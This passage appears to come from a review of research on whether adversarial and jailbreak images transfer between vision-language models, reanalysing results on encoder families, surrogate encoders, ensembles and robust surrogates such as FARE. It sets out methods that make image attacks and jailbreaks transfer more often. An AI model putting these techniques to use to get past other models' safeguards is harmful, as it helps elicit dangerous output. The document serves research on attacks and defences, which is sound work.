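This is decent evidence that similarity matters. But training one model on another's answers makes both its behavior and its representations more like the other's, and either change could have helped the jailbreaks transfer. The result also fits poorly with a strict division between data space and representation space. Text jailbreaks are data-space attacks, so on the simple version of the theory their transfer shouldn't depend on internal geometry at all. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* reports that it does, and by different amounts for different jailbreaks. Prompts that give the model a persona transferred far more often than prompts written in cipher.

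### Are pixels a representation?

The weakest step in the argument is applying the theory to jailbreak images. Every VLM takes pixels as input, as every image classifier does, so an altered image is a data-space attack by the theory's definition and should be able to transfer.

The researchers respond that images behave as if they were representation-space attacks. A shared tokenizer splits text into pieces from a fixed list, whereas each VLM passes images through its own projector. According to the ICLR version, the same alteration to an image therefore produces vectors at right angles to each other in different models, which prevents transfer.

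Altered images can still transfer between models whose internal vectors are at right angles. In the proof, however far $Q$ rotates the second model's vectors from the first's, an altered input has exactly the same effect on both models, because the second model's weights cancel the rotation. The cosine of 0.03 applies only when someone computes a vector in one model and inserts it into the other. When someone uploads a picture, each model computes its own vectors in its own coordinates.

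The comparison with text has a similar problem. Llama, Mistral and Gemma don't all use the same tokenizer, and each has its own embedding table, which is as model-specific as a projector. If mapping inputs to vectors differently were enough to stop an attack from transferring, text attacks wouldn't transfer between these models. But text attacks did transfer in the paper's own experiments on Prismatic, which included all three families.

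Meta's Chameleon family is a further difficulty. These models have no projector and convert images into entries from a fixed list, much as a tokenizer does with text, yet Rando and colleagues found in 2024 that jailbreak images transferred poorly between the Chameleon models they tested. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* suggests that these models, too, have dissimilar internal representations of images. That may be true, but the explanation then no longer involves the projector, only some unspecified difference between the models.

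A weaker version of the theory survives these objections. An image gives the optimizer a great many small, continuous adjustments, so an output-optimized attack can exploit sensitivities peculiar to one model, as in the toy example. Text offers fewer, coarser choices. On this view, attacks differ mainly in how much they rely on features that only one model has, and they could fall anywhere on that scale. The researchers make a similar point when they discuss other studies in which images did transfer. Those studies altered images in more meaningful ways, aimed for generally toxic output, or targeted a particular response, whereas the researchers' own images had to make a model comply with any harmful request. They suggest that this demanding goal may make the images especially dependent on one model.

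The distinction matters in practice because the ICLR version recommends misaligned internal interfaces as a natural defense. Rotating the coordinates between a model's projector and its backbone, and compensating in the next layer, would stop an attacker who inserts vectors at that point but not one who alters the image, because the model would still compute the same answer for every image.

### From coordinates to encoder families

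The same reasoning applies to the claim that embedding attacks transfer within an encoder family but rarely across families. Theory supports transfer between two VLMs with the same frozen encoder, most strongly for attacks that closely match a real picture's embedding. If the encoders have been trained further, the prediction is weaker, and theory doesn't determine by how much.

It is tempting to use the theory for the second half as well. Encoders from different families have unrelated coordinates, the argument would go, so an attack on one should be close to random for another. Consider, though, two encoders that differ only by a rotation. The same picture would get nearly perpendicular embeddings from them, yet a rotation preserves angles within each encoder's own space:

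$$\cos(Q^{-1}u,\, Q^{-1}v) = \cos(u, v)$$

If an altered image of an armchair has the same embedding as an image of a sports car in one of these encoders, the two images also share an embedding in the other. The attack therefore transfers perfectly between the two networks, even though their vectors look unrelated.

Encoders from different families, such as CLIP and SigLIP, surely differ by more than a rotation. They may respond to different details in the pixels, and an attack that exploits a detail only CLIP responds to will do little to SigLIP. How many details both respond to depends on what the two networks learned, which can't be determined by a proof about coordinates.

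## Experiments that change the encoder used to make the attack

The most direct test of the encoder-family claim is to make the same attack on several encoders and test all the resulting images on one target. If the claim is right, the success rate should be high for images made with the target's own encoder and close to zero for images made with encoders from other families. Researchers can also keep the surrogate encoder fixed and vary the target. Most published experiments of either kind use embedding-disrupting attacks, where any wrong answer counts as a success, so there is less evidence about attacks designed to produce a chosen caption.

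### Four surrogates against LLaVA

Zhang and colleagues tested their Grounding-Driven Attack and three older attacks on LLaVA-1.5, with four different encoders as the surrogate. They took 1,000 photographs from Flickr30k, a standard collection of captioned pictures, set the perturbation budget at 8/255, and asked LLaVA to describe each altered photograph in one sentence. A second VLM judged whether the description could fit the clean photograph.

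The older attacks differ in what they move the image's embedding away from. Attack-Bard, from Dong and colleagues' work on Google's chatbot, moves it away from the original image's embedding. An attack by Cui and colleagues moves it away from a caption's embedding. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2024) introduced VT-Attack in *Break the Visual Perception*. It simultaneously moves each patch vector away from its original value, each patch vector away from the center of its original cluster of similar patches, and the summary vector away from the caption. They claim transfer only to VLMs that use the same image encoder.

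| Surrogate | Grounding-Driven Attack | VT-Attack | Cui and colleagues | Attack-Bard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-L/14 | 55.4% | 46.0% | 41.8% | 38.4% |
| CLIP-B/16 | 36.6% | 28.4% | 28.4% | 21.0% |
| SigLIP | 34.2% | 28.4% | 19.8% | 24.6% |
| DINOv2-B | 19.6% | 19.2% | 16.0% | 16.4% |

LLaVA contains a version of CLIP-L/14, and every attack worked best when made on that encoder, as the claim predicts. But images made on SigLIP, an encoder from another family, still reached 34.2%, which is more than half the rate from CLIP-L/14 and too high to call rare.

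The CLIP-B/16 row is the most informative. OpenAI trained this smaller network with the same loss and on the same images as CLIP-L/14, but trained it separately, so the two share no weights. If similar training were enough for transfer, attacks made with CLIP-B/16 should transfer clearly better than attacks made with SigLIP. With the Grounding-Driven Attack they do better by 2.4 points, a gap that chance could easily produce on 1,000 images, and with Attack-Bard they do worse.

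Attack-Bard gives the cleanest comparison of the four attacks because it uses only image vectors. The other three also compare the image with a caption. DINOv2 has no text encoder to embed the caption, so those three must have been modified to run on it, and some of the drop in the last row may come from the modified attacks being weaker.

CLIP-B/16 is much smaller than CLIP-L/14, so the difference between those two rows could come from size as well as from which encoder was used. An L/14 network trained by someone else on other data would have been a better control. In the CLIP-B/16 results, the rows for VT-Attack and for Cui and colleagues' attack match in all seven columns, including six similarity scores given to four decimal places. Two different attacks are very unlikely to match this closely, so one row is probably a copying error and at least one of the 28.4% figures is unreliable.

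The table also gives no rate for unaltered photographs, and the judge will reject some accurate captions. The rate of these false rejections can't be much above 16%, the lowest score any attack got on LLaVA, but they could account for almost all of the DINOv2 rates.

A more basic problem is that LLaVA is the only target. CLIP-L/14 may do best because LLaVA contains it, or because attacks made with it transfer well in general. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) supports the second explanation. It made targeted attacks on one surrogate at a time and got better results with CLIP than with SigLIP or ImageBind, an encoder that puts images, text and sound in one space. Its method is aimed mainly at ordinary image classifiers, which aren't built on any of the three.

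### One surrogate against six models

Zhang and colleagues also held the surrogate fixed at CLIP-L/14 and changed the target. The table below gives their results for VT-Attack. The similarity column shows the drop in similarity between the caption and the clean image, as scored by a group of CLIP models. The last column comes from a separate test on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories. It gives the net share of originally correct labels that the attack made wrong, assuming, as before, that the published figures are plain error rates.

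| Target | Encoder | Captions judged wrong | Fall in similarity | Correct labels overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 99.8% | 0.126 | 100% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 46.0% | 0.012 | 61% |
| InternVL3 | InternViT | 31.6% | 0.011 | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Redesigned ViT | 31.4% | 0.009 | 41% |
| Kimi-VL | MoonViT | 28.2% | 0.007 | 46% |
| BLIP-2 | EVA-CLIP | 27.6% | 0.013 | 76% |

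In the caption column, the two CLIP-based models rank highest, which fits the claim. But they are 54 points apart, while LLaVA is only 14 points above the best of the other models. An attacker who knew only that a model uses CLIP-L/14 would therefore be very unsure of the result.

Finer differences in lineage don't predict transfer either. The 8-billion-parameter InternVL3 tested here reportedly uses a retrained CLIP ViT-L/14 encoder. If so, its encoder belongs to the same family as LLaVA's, yet its caption rate is level with that of Qwen2.5-VL, whose developers trained their encoder from scratch. EVA-CLIP, which started from a network trained to imitate CLIP's features, comes last.

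The classification results fit the claim even less well. BLIP-2 lost a larger share of its correct labels than LLaVA did, and all four models outside the CLIP rows lost at least 41%. CIFAR-10 pictures are 32 pixels wide and look blurry once enlarged, so it may be unusually easy to make models misclassify them. Even so, an attack computed on one encoder substantially reduced the accuracy of models with other encoders.

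The same researchers' question-answering results are probably misleading, although they appear to count even more strongly against the claim. Kimi-VL's error rate rose from 8.0% to 54.2% under VT-Attack, but every attack in the comparison raised it above 50%, including ones that had little effect on captions. The questions ask about text in the images. If the researchers shrank the images to the surrogate's input size before altering them, the resizing would have removed much of the small text regardless of the attack. This is a guess, but it would explain why such different attacks produced nearly the same error rate.

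### Why OpenFlamingo and LLaVA differ

Both models use OpenAI's ViT-L/14, and in theory a frozen shared encoder reacts identically in both. That doesn't account for the gap between 99.8% and 46.0%. Zhang and colleagues don't test an explanation, so the one below is an inference.

The most likely cause is the difference in CLIP resolution. OpenFlamingo uses the 224-pixel version, and LLaVA-1.5 uses the 336-pixel version, which has had extra training. "CLIP ViT-L/14" without a number usually means the 224-pixel version. If that was the surrogate, OpenFlamingo contained an exact copy of it, while LLaVA contained a closely related encoder that also received an enlarged picture cut into a different grid of patches. The similarity column supports this, because LLaVA's similarity fell by 0.012, which is in the range of the models with other encoders, while OpenFlamingo's fell by ten times as much.

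Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VEAttack*, ran VT-Attack against the same two models with half the perturbation budget (4/255) and ten times as many optimization steps. They scored captions with CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches several written by people. LLaVA fell from 115.5 to 12.2 and OpenFlamingo from 79.7 to 21.6, so this time LLaVA lost more. LLaVA evidently has no special resistance to attacks on CLIP.

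Mei and colleagues probably ran LLaVA with the same encoder they attacked. They give 16 as the square root of the number of patches in their encoder, which matches the 16 by 16 grid of the 224-pixel version, whereas standard LLaVA-1.5 has a 24 by 24 grid. They also fitted LLaVA with other versions of CLIP for some tests. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, list the standard public release of LLaVA-1.5. Repeating Zhang and colleagues' test with the 336-pixel encoder as the surrogate would settle the matter with little effort.

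The encoder layer that the attack targets could matter too. LLaVA uses the second-to-last layer, while part of the Grounding-Driven Attack targets the last. This effect is probably smaller, because an attack can hardly change the last layer's vectors without also changing the previous layer's.

Some of the gap also comes from OpenFlamingo being easier to fool in general. It was wrong on 54.0% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures, compared with 7.2% for LLaVA. Images that Zhang and colleagues optimized through the full BLIP-2 model, which has a different encoder, fooled OpenFlamingo 59.4% of the time and the other open models between 23% and 28%. But this weakness can't explain the whole gap, because OpenFlamingo's captions for clean photographs matched the pictures as well as LLaVA's did.

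### Where in the picture the attack lands

Zhang and colleagues offer their own reason for weak transfer, which is that models rely on different parts of the same picture. Their evidence is the overlap score of 0.112 between the fifths of the picture that matter most to LLaVA and to CLIP, which is no better than chance. The score divides the area the two regions share by the area they cover together. Two fifths placed at random share 4% of the picture on average and cover 36% together, which gives about

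$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.2}{0.2 + 0.2 - 0.2 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.04}{0.36} \approx 0.111$$

*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) makes a similar point with attention maps from ten encoders. The maps focus on visibly different places, though the paper illustrates this with a single picture.

Low overlap does not fully explain the role of encoder families. LLaVA gets its visual information from CLIP, yet the overlap was at chance. CLIP-L/14 was the best of the four surrogates for LLaVA, but it should have been a poor one if low overlap stopped attacks.

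The idea led to a better attack, the Grounding-Driven Attack. Zhang and colleagues use CLIP to find the image regions that correspond to words in a caption, such as the dog in "a dog on the grass", and allow larger changes there. By the same overlap measure, VT-Attack's changes were nearly unrelated to these regions (0.130), while the Grounding-Driven Attack's matched them much more closely (0.294). About 45% of the most-altered fifth of the image fell in the most relevant fifth, compared with 23% for VT-Attack.

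Their step-by-step comparison shows what the improvements did within and outside CLIP:

| Version of the attack | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves the image away from the original only | 39.0% | 25.0% | 23.5% |
| Also moves it away from the caption | 44.2% | 30.0% | 28.7% |
| Also targets the patches tied to each noun | 48.8% | 31.2% | 35.4% |
| Also concentrates the budget on relevant regions | 55.4% | 39.0% | 41.2% |

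All three targets gained between 14 and 18 points, and LLaVA's lead over the other two stayed at roughly 15. A better attack from the wrong encoder can thus beat an ordinary one from the right encoder. The full attack scored 41.2% on InternVL3, against 38.4% for Attack-Bard on LLaVA. (Part of the last step's gain may come from larger changes to some pixels, since this attack treats 8/255 as an average.)

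### Surrogates and targets crossed

To separate the effect of kinship from the general quality of a surrogate, researchers need to make adversarial images on several encoders and test each set on models that contain each of those encoders. Mei and colleagues' experiments with VEAttack come closest to this.

VEAttack is about as simple as an embedding-disrupting attack can be. It alters the image so that the patch vectors point as far as possible from their original directions, and leaves out the caption, the language model and CLIP's summary vector. Mei and colleagues give a theoretical reason for preferring the patch vectors. If an attack changes the summary vector by some amount, they calculate, the change that carries over to the patch vectors is at most about

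$$\frac{3}{\sqrt{n}}$$

times as large, where $n$ is the number of patches. With 256 patches that is 3/16, or less than a fifth. The derivation looks at a single layer that gives every patch nearly equal attention, so the exact number isn't worth much, but the experiment agrees with its direction. Attacking the summary vector at 4/255 lowered LLaVA's CIDEr score from 115.5 to 25.5, and attacking the patch vectors lowered it to 7.1.

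They also ask whether the projector could absorb the damage. For a projector that is one matrix $W$, the change it passes on has a guaranteed minimum size:

$$\lVert \Delta z_{\text{after}} \rVert \;\ge\; \sigma_{\min}(W)\,\lVert \Delta z_{\text{before}} \rVert$$

Here $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest factor by which the matrix scales the length of any vector, and they measured 0.597 in LLaVA-1.5's projection layer. This counts against the idea that projectors block attacks on embeddings. It doesn't disprove the idea for this model, because LLaVA-1.5's projector has two layers with a nonlinear step between them, and a large change in the language backbone's input doesn't have to change the answer.

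When the same encoder was attacked, the smaller LLaVA's score fell to 7.1, the larger one's from 119.2 to 6.5, and OpenFlamingo's from 79.7 to 3.7. These models have different language backbones, so the backbone made little difference to this kind of attack once the encoder was the same.

The next table shows how well attacks transfer between models. Each number is the percentage drop in CIDEr score, calculated from the published scores, and a negative number means the score rose. TeCoA and FARE are versions of CLIP-L/14 that other researchers fine-tuned to withstand attacks.

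| Images made on | LLaVA with CLIP | LLaVA with TeCoA | LLaVA with FARE | MiniGPT-4 | mPLUG-Owl2 | Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 97 | −4 | 2 | 43 | 6 | 5 |
| TeCoA | 81 | 71 | 75 | 89 | 27 | 26 |
| FARE | 66 | 38 | 53 | 91 | 33 | 27 |
| mPLUG-Owl2's encoder | 1 | – | – | – | 93 | 5 |
| Qwen-VL's encoder | −3 | – | – | – | 3 | 86 |

The perturbation budget was 8/255 for transfer between versions of CLIP and 16/255 everywhere else. The clean and attacked scores don't come from exactly the same pictures, so differences of a few percent between them aren't meaningful.

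On their own, the CLIP, mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL rows are strong evidence for the claim. Images made on each of these encoders lower the caption scores of the model that contains it (by 97%, 93% and 86%) but barely affect the other two models. These large drops show that all three encoders can be attacked effectively. The failed transfers even had twice the budget of the attack on LLaVA.

Mei and colleagues were surprised that mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL were such poor surrogates. They suggest that large encoders trained inside a VLM develop specialized features, and that smaller encoders may lack the capacity to react to complex alterations. The first suggestion is reasonable, but the second is speculative and doesn't explain why images made on plain CLIP also fail on mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL.

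Their supporting evidence is a plot of 100 patch vectors from LLaVA, mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL, in which the three encoders' vectors form separate clusters. This plot is not conclusive, because attacks can transfer even between encoders whose vectors look unrelated.

Resolution may again be part of the reason. Both mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL normally take pictures 448 pixels wide. When a model with a 224-pixel encoder shrinks such a picture, it averages neighboring pixels and removes some of the attack's fine pattern. This would weaken attacks made on the 448-pixel encoders and tested on 224-pixel models, but not attacks in the opposite direction.

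The mPLUG-Owl2 result also conflicts with the claim in one respect. According to most descriptions, the model's encoder began as CLIP ViT-L/14 and was trained further inside the VLM. If so, CLIP and mPLUG-Owl2 belong to one family, yet a 16/255 attack on CLIP lowered mPLUG-Owl2's score by only 6%.

### Encoders trained to resist attacks

TeCoA and FARE descend from CLIP, but images made on CLIP had little effect on models that used them. LLaVA's score fell by 2% with FARE and rose slightly with TeCoA, and OpenFlamingo behaved the same way with these encoders. In the other direction, images made on FARE lowered the score of LLaVA with plain CLIP by 66%, and images made on TeCoA lowered it by 81%. The encoders are related in the same way whichever one is used to make the attack, so descent alone can't predict this difference.

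The robust encoders' training explains this result. During adversarial fine-tuning, the developer repeatedly alters training images to mislead the encoder, within a budget of 4/255 for both encoders, and trains it to still give sound outputs. The encoder stops reacting to faint, brittle patterns, so an attacker who computes gradients on it has to find changes that still move its output. These changes tend to involve features that other encoders also respond to. Plain CLIP reacts to many brittle patterns, so an attack on it can succeed with changes that affect only CLIP.

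Mei and colleagues checked this by measuring how far the patch vectors moved over 100 attack steps. Images optimized on FARE moved plain CLIP's patch vectors a lot from early on, while images optimized on plain CLIP moved FARE's little at any point. This fits the explanation, but it is mostly the same transfer result measured one stage earlier in the model.

The robust surrogates also did much better outside the CLIP family. MiniGPT-4 uses BLIP-2's EVA-CLIP encoder, and its score fell by 43% with images made with plain CLIP and 91% with images made with FARE. The drop grew from 6% to 33% on mPLUG-Owl2 and from 5% to 27% on Qwen-VL. These attacks used a budget of 16/255, at which alterations often become visible, so the results don't show that a robust surrogate would do as well at 8/255. Still, the surrogate's robustness, which is unrelated to the target's family, made a bigger difference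 here than most differences in how closely the surrogate and target are related.

A test on image-caption retrieval gave a similar result. The model ranks captions for a picture, and the attack succeeds if the correct caption isn't first. With plain CLIP as the surrogate, VEAttack succeeded 16.6% of the time on ALBEF, a separately developed image-text model, and 44.1% on a CLIP built from a convolutional network instead of a transformer. Switching the surrogate to FARE raised these rates to 35.4% and 55.2%. The convolutional CLIP shares neither weights nor architecture type with the surrogate, so its higher rate than ALBEF's may reflect similar training. It may also just be a weaker model.

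Mei and colleagues call the pattern a Möbius band, because making encoders more robust also gives attackers better surrogates. Some figures in the paper's text do not match its published scores. In a comparison on MiniGPT-4 and mPLUG-Owl2, the text gives CIDEr scores of 13.7 and 65.1 after VEAttack, but the table lists 10.0 and 40.4. The text also gives 58.5% as the average drop in CLIP-based models' scores on FARE images, but the published scores work out to about 53%. Neither discrepancy is large enough to change the pattern.

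### When the attacker wants a chosen caption

Embedding-matching attacks probably transfer less well across families than the disrupting attacks above, because an alteration that stops two encoders from recognizing an armchair might not make both encode it as a sports car.

Later matching attacks on VLMs followed the method that Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2023, usually called AttackVLM. After testing their images on other models, they refined them using the target's own answers, so the refined results don't measure transfer alone. *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, from the same year, extended matching to encoders that place several kinds of input in one space. An attacker could alter a picture or a sound so that its embedding matched almost any chosen text, which misled systems that used the embedding. Neither study was designed to measure how success falls with the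 distance between encoder families.

Later studies have used AttackVLM as a baseline, which provides some figures for a single surrogate. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy ran it from one CLIP encoder and counted success only when the answer described the chosen target image. It averaged 12.4% on open models and stayed in single digits on closed ones. The open-model average is well below most of the rates for attacks that disrupt captions, but it combines models with different encoders, so we can't tell whether those related to CLIP did better. Mei and colleagues also report results for "AttackVLM-ii", but their version pushes CLIP's summary vector away from the original image's, so those results don't measure how well an attack matches a target.

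More recent matching attacks rarely use only one encoder. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) reports that five of the seven attacks it covers use at least three CLIP-type networks together. Attackers combine encoders because it works better, but this makes it hard to tell what each encoder contributes.

*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) comes closest to a controlled comparison. It studies attacks in which an altered image leads an AI agent to ignore a price limit, so the goal is a particular mistake but not a chosen caption. With CLIP ViT-L/14 as the reference encoder, the attack succeeded 82% of the time on that encoder, 52% on EVA-CLIP, 45% on SigLIP and 39% on InternViT. The researchers call the test preliminary and the figures rounded and indicative, and they conclude that the attack partly exploits features specific to CLIP. The rates fall in the order that model lineage would suggest,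 with EVA-CLIP closest to CLIP, though even the lowest is nearly half the reference rate.

It is unclear whether attacks lose more of their effect across encoder families when they aim for a chosen outcome than when they only disrupt the model's output. In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, attacks aimed at a particular mistake kept 48% to 63% of their CLIP rate on the three other encoders. Among disrupting attacks, the Grounding-Driven Attack kept 60% to 74% of its LLaVA rate on the four models outside the CLIP rows, but only 33% to 41% of its OpenFlamingo rate. VEAttack kept 44% of its effect on MiniGPT-4 and about 5% on Qwen-VL. The results for disrupting attacks therefore range from about 5% to 74%, which includes the full range from *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*.

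Matching attacks from a single encoder seem to succeed less often overall. None of these studies can show whether their success also drops more across families, because none ran matching and disrupting attacks from the same encoders, at the same budget, on models that contain each of those encoders.

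## Jailbreak images tested across models with shared parts

Most of the embedding attacks described so far only had to make a caption wrong. Jailbreak images are usually output-optimized, and they succeed only if the VLM helps with a harmful request.

The main evidence on whether these images transfer comes from Schaeffer and colleagues, who tested more than 40 open VLMs in 2024. Most of these models belong to Prismatic, a suite that Karamcheti, Nair and colleagues introduced in *Prismatic VLMs* (2024) to study VLM design by changing one choice at a time. Schaeffer and colleagues used Prismatic's code to train 18 more models, combining each of six language backbones with each of three vision encoders: CLIP, SigLIP, and SigLIP fused with DINOv2. The fused encoder concatenates the two networks' vectors for each image patch, so it shares one of its two networks with a plain SigLIP model.

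### No transfer from one model or from eight

The researchers attacked 30 of the models one at a time, starting from either random noise or a photograph and using three collections of harmful requests. Claude 3 Opus rated the answers from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful and helpful), and the researchers rescaled the ratings to 0–100%. A score of 40% therefore means an average rating of 2.6, not that 40% of the answers were harmful. They also tried two classifiers built for this purpose, but dropped them because the results often differed from the researchers' own judgments.

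Every image jailbroke the model it was made on, and safety training of the language backbone didn't slow the attack down. None of the images transferred to any other model, even when the target had the same encoder or the same backbone.

Attacking several models at once often improves transfer between image classifiers, so the researchers also optimized images against three groups of eight VLMs. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group and none outside it. Jailbreaking eight models took about as many optimization steps as jailbreaking one, which suggests that eight models constrain the image very little. The researchers roughly estimate that there are $10^{100}$ possible texts of the length used in a well-known text attack, compared with $10^{2{,}000{,}000}$ possible images of the size they used.

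### The encoders were almost certainly frozen

A failure to transfer between VLMs that use CLIP is less surprising if each has its own fine-tuned version. Two "CLIP models" would then process the same picture differently, and the failure would be weak evidence about the effect of sharing an encoder.

Prismatic's standard recipe keeps the encoder frozen. Its two-stage version follows LLaVA's training, and its one-stage version skips the first stage, in which only the projector is trained. Karamcheti and colleagues also tried training the encoder, but this significantly worsened benchmark results, especially on locating objects, so they kept it frozen in their other experiments. Schaeffer and colleagues used the same code and mention only the projector and the backbone when describing VLM training, though they don't explicitly say that their encoders were frozen.

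The paper lists one encoder only as CLIP ViT-L/14, but Prismatic has CLIP models at more than one resolution, so some of the matching pairs may have closely related encoders rather than identical ones. Prismatic models also differ in whether they crop, pad or stretch images to make them square, but this should hardly matter here because the jailbreak images were already square.

So in many of these tests, the target's encoder must have produced the same vectors as the attacked model's encoder, but the attack still failed because its effect was lost in the projector or the backbone. For output-optimized attacks, meeting the first condition for transfer, that the alteration also shifts the output of the target's encoder, does little by itself to make the attack succeed.

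### Near-copies of the attacked model

The researchers then tested an easier case for transfer, using four Prismatic models that started from the same CLIP encoder, Vicuna backbone and random projector weights. One had trained on LLaVA-1.5's instruction data, and the other three on that data plus one or two further datasets. An image made to jailbreak the first model raised the harmfulness score of the others from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the attacked model. If the attacked model also started near 15%, the increase in the other models was about a third to three-fifths as large.

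Transfer weakened with further training. Schaeffer and colleagues attacked a model trained for one epoch (one full pass over the data) and tested the image on versions trained for 1.25, 1.5, 2 and 3 epochs. The three-epoch version scored about 40%, compared with about 30% without an attack. They mention elsewhere that success rates can vary by 10 points from random sampling alone, so the attack may have had no effect on that version.

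They describe these versions as checkpoints of one model. Karamcheti and colleagues, who trained the originals, describe models trained for different numbers of epochs, which could also mean separate runs from one starting point. Karamcheti and colleagues fixed the starting weights and the order of the data, so the versions would be closely related either way. The encoder was frozen, so the decline must come from changes in the projector and backbone.

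An image made on a one-stage model did not transfer to its two-stage counterpart, even though both started from identical parts. The two-stage model's projector had first trained alone on 558,000 captioned images that the one-stage model never saw. The extra data can't fully explain the result, since models trained with added datasets were still partly vulnerable. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that how a VLM feeds the encoder's output into the language model is critical. This is plausible, but it is based on a single pair of models. One-stage and two-stage training also give similar benchmark results, so two VLMs can perform about equally well without sharing this weakness.

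The last experiment used nine closely related models, which were the one-stage model and eight variants, each with one change to its training (added data, more epochs or two stages). Each test held out one model as the transfer target and attacked some or all of the others. Transfer was better when two models were attacked than when only one was. When all eight were attacked, transfer was close to the maximum for every target except the two-stage model, where it was still zero.

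Why would eight near-copies work when eight assorted models didn't? A simplified calculation shows how both results could come from the same cause. Suppose each model's harmfulness score rises fastest along a direction made of two parts: a part $c$ common to all the models, and a part $u$ that is peculiar to the model and at right angles to everything else. An attacker who moves along the average direction of $N$ models gets this fraction of the effect on a new one:

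$$r_N = \frac{|c|^2}{|c|^2 + |u|^2/N}$$

Averaging partly cancels the parts peculiar to each model but keeps the common part. If the two parts are equally long, $r$ is 0.5 with one attacked model, 0.67 with two and 0.89 with eight, which is roughly the pattern among the near-copies. If $r$ is only 0.02 with one attacked model, it is still only 0.14 with eight. If there is no common part, as the two-stage result suggests, attacking more models doesn't help. Real VLMs are not this simple, and nobody has measured $c$ and $u$ for these models. Still, the calculation shows that adding surrogates helps most when they are very similar to the target.

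### Why a shared encoder matters more for embedding attacks

Mei and colleagues attacked the CLIP encoder in two sizes of LLaVA and in OpenFlamingo. Caption scores fell by more than 90% in all three models, even though their backbones differ. An embedding attack has to do little more than shift the encoder's output by a large amount, and that shift is the same in every model that uses the same frozen encoder.

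A jailbreak image also causes the same displacement in both models. But the optimizer can settle on encoder outputs that only the attacked model's projector and backbone turn into a harmful answer, as in the earlier example of models A and B.

*Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (Rando, Korevaar and colleagues, 2024) describes attacks on Meta's Chameleon models, which are VLMs of a different design. Gradients can't pass through the step that converts an image into entries from a fixed list, so the researchers trained small networks to stand in for it. Images made using one of these networks jailbroke the smaller Chameleon model on 70% of requests while the network was in place, and on 0% when the model processed them normally. With another network, the rate fell from 71.3% to 47.5%. The image encoder and the language model were the same throughout, so changing the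 step between them was enough to weaken or stop the attack.

Some of the difference from embedding attacks may come from how success is scored. An attack can ruin a caption just by removing the information in a picture, but a jailbreak has to push the model toward a particular kind of answer. An image could thoroughly disrupt a second VLM's output without making it harmful, and Schaeffer and colleagues would count that as no transfer. Testing this would require making both types of image on one Prismatic model, then scoring captions and harmful answers on the others.

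Their result is therefore consistent with the claim that embedding attacks transfer within an encoder family, but it means the claim shouldn't be extended to every attack that uses an image.

### A claim of successful transfer

Niu, Ren and colleagues (2024) report the opposite result in *Jailbreaking Attack against Multimodal Large Language Model*. They made jailbreak images on versions of MiniGPT-4, a VLM with an EVA-CLIP encoder, and tested them on four other VLMs with 100 new harmful requests. The surrogates were two versions with Vicuna backbones, and a further test added one with Llama 2. The next table gives the success rates. Its encoder and backbone columns are partly based on generally accepted accounts of these models.

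| Target | Encoder | Backbone | Vicuna surrogates | Llama 2 added | Two images combined | Direct harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl2 | From CLIP | Llama 2 | 49% | 55% | 59% | 59% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | EVA-CLIP | Llama 2 | 34% | 41% | 59% | 25% |
| InstructBLIP | EVA-CLIP | Vicuna or FlanT5 | 23% | 24% | 33% | 6% |
| LLaVA | CLIP | Vicuna | 24% | 25% | 28% | 28% |

The last column gives the rate of harmful answers to the request. In the combined rate, Niu and colleagues also count answers that partly describe a harmful picture and answers that only repeat or rephrase the request. For InstructBLIP, these two kinds of answer make up 27 of the 33 points.

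In an appendix, Schaeffer and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the disagreement with this study, but do not claim to be sure of any. The most serious is that Niu and colleagues give no success rates for the targets without an attack. LLaVA's rate of about 25% is close to what Schaeffer and colleagues see from their own VLMs with no adversarial image. Niu and colleagues also present a fake news story about a politician as an example of transfer to LLaVA. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave LLaVA the same request with no image, it wrote nearly the same story.

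They also argue that many of the differences in the table are too small to be meaningful, which seems right. With 100 requests and a true rate of 25%, chance would typically move the result by about 4 points in either direction, so LLaVA's rates of 24%, 25% and 28% are indistinguishable.

Two of Schaeffer and colleagues' other points are harder to accept as they stand. They write that Niu and colleagues count any answer as a success unless it opens with a stock refusal, so nonsense would count. But Niu and colleagues write that they treat irrelevant answers as failures. Schaeffer and colleagues may have found the discrepancy in the code, since they complain that some papers in this field misdescribe their methods in ways that only the code reveals. They also suggest that starting from a harmful picture, such as a grenade, inflated the success rates, but Niu and colleagues describe starting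 from a plain gray image in the type of attack they used for their transfer tests.

The objections largely rule out the LLaVA result as evidence of transfer, and the paper's own breakdown shows that the InstructBLIP result is weak. The objections don't explain the 59% on mPLUG-Owl2, which consists entirely of direct harmful answers. That would be substantial transfer if mPLUG-Owl2 normally refuses such requests, but it could be no transfer at all if the model often complies without the jailbreak image. Niu and colleagues' figures don't show which is the case.

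Even taken at face value, the results don't show better transfer to models whose encoders match the surrogates'. InstructBLIP gave the fewest direct harmful answers, although it uses the same kind of EVA-CLIP encoder as the surrogates. The most came from mPLUG-Owl2, whose encoder is most likely derived from CLIP.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Later studies mostly agree that ordinary jailbreak images transfer poorly, though none repeats the comparison of shared parts on a new set of models. At about the same time as Schaeffer and colleagues, Rando and colleagues reported that their images did not transfer between Chameleon models. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* attributes the failure to mismatched internal representations, but it is not independent confirmation because Schaeffer is one of its authors and it relies on the earlier failures.

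In *FORCE*, Lin, Paren and colleagues (2025) also call the transfer of such images extremely limited. They found that images made on LLaVA-1.5 stopped working even on that model after very small changes to its weights or to the pixels. This fits the loss of transfer during further training, although a deliberately chosen change to the weights may do more damage than an equally large change from ordinary training.

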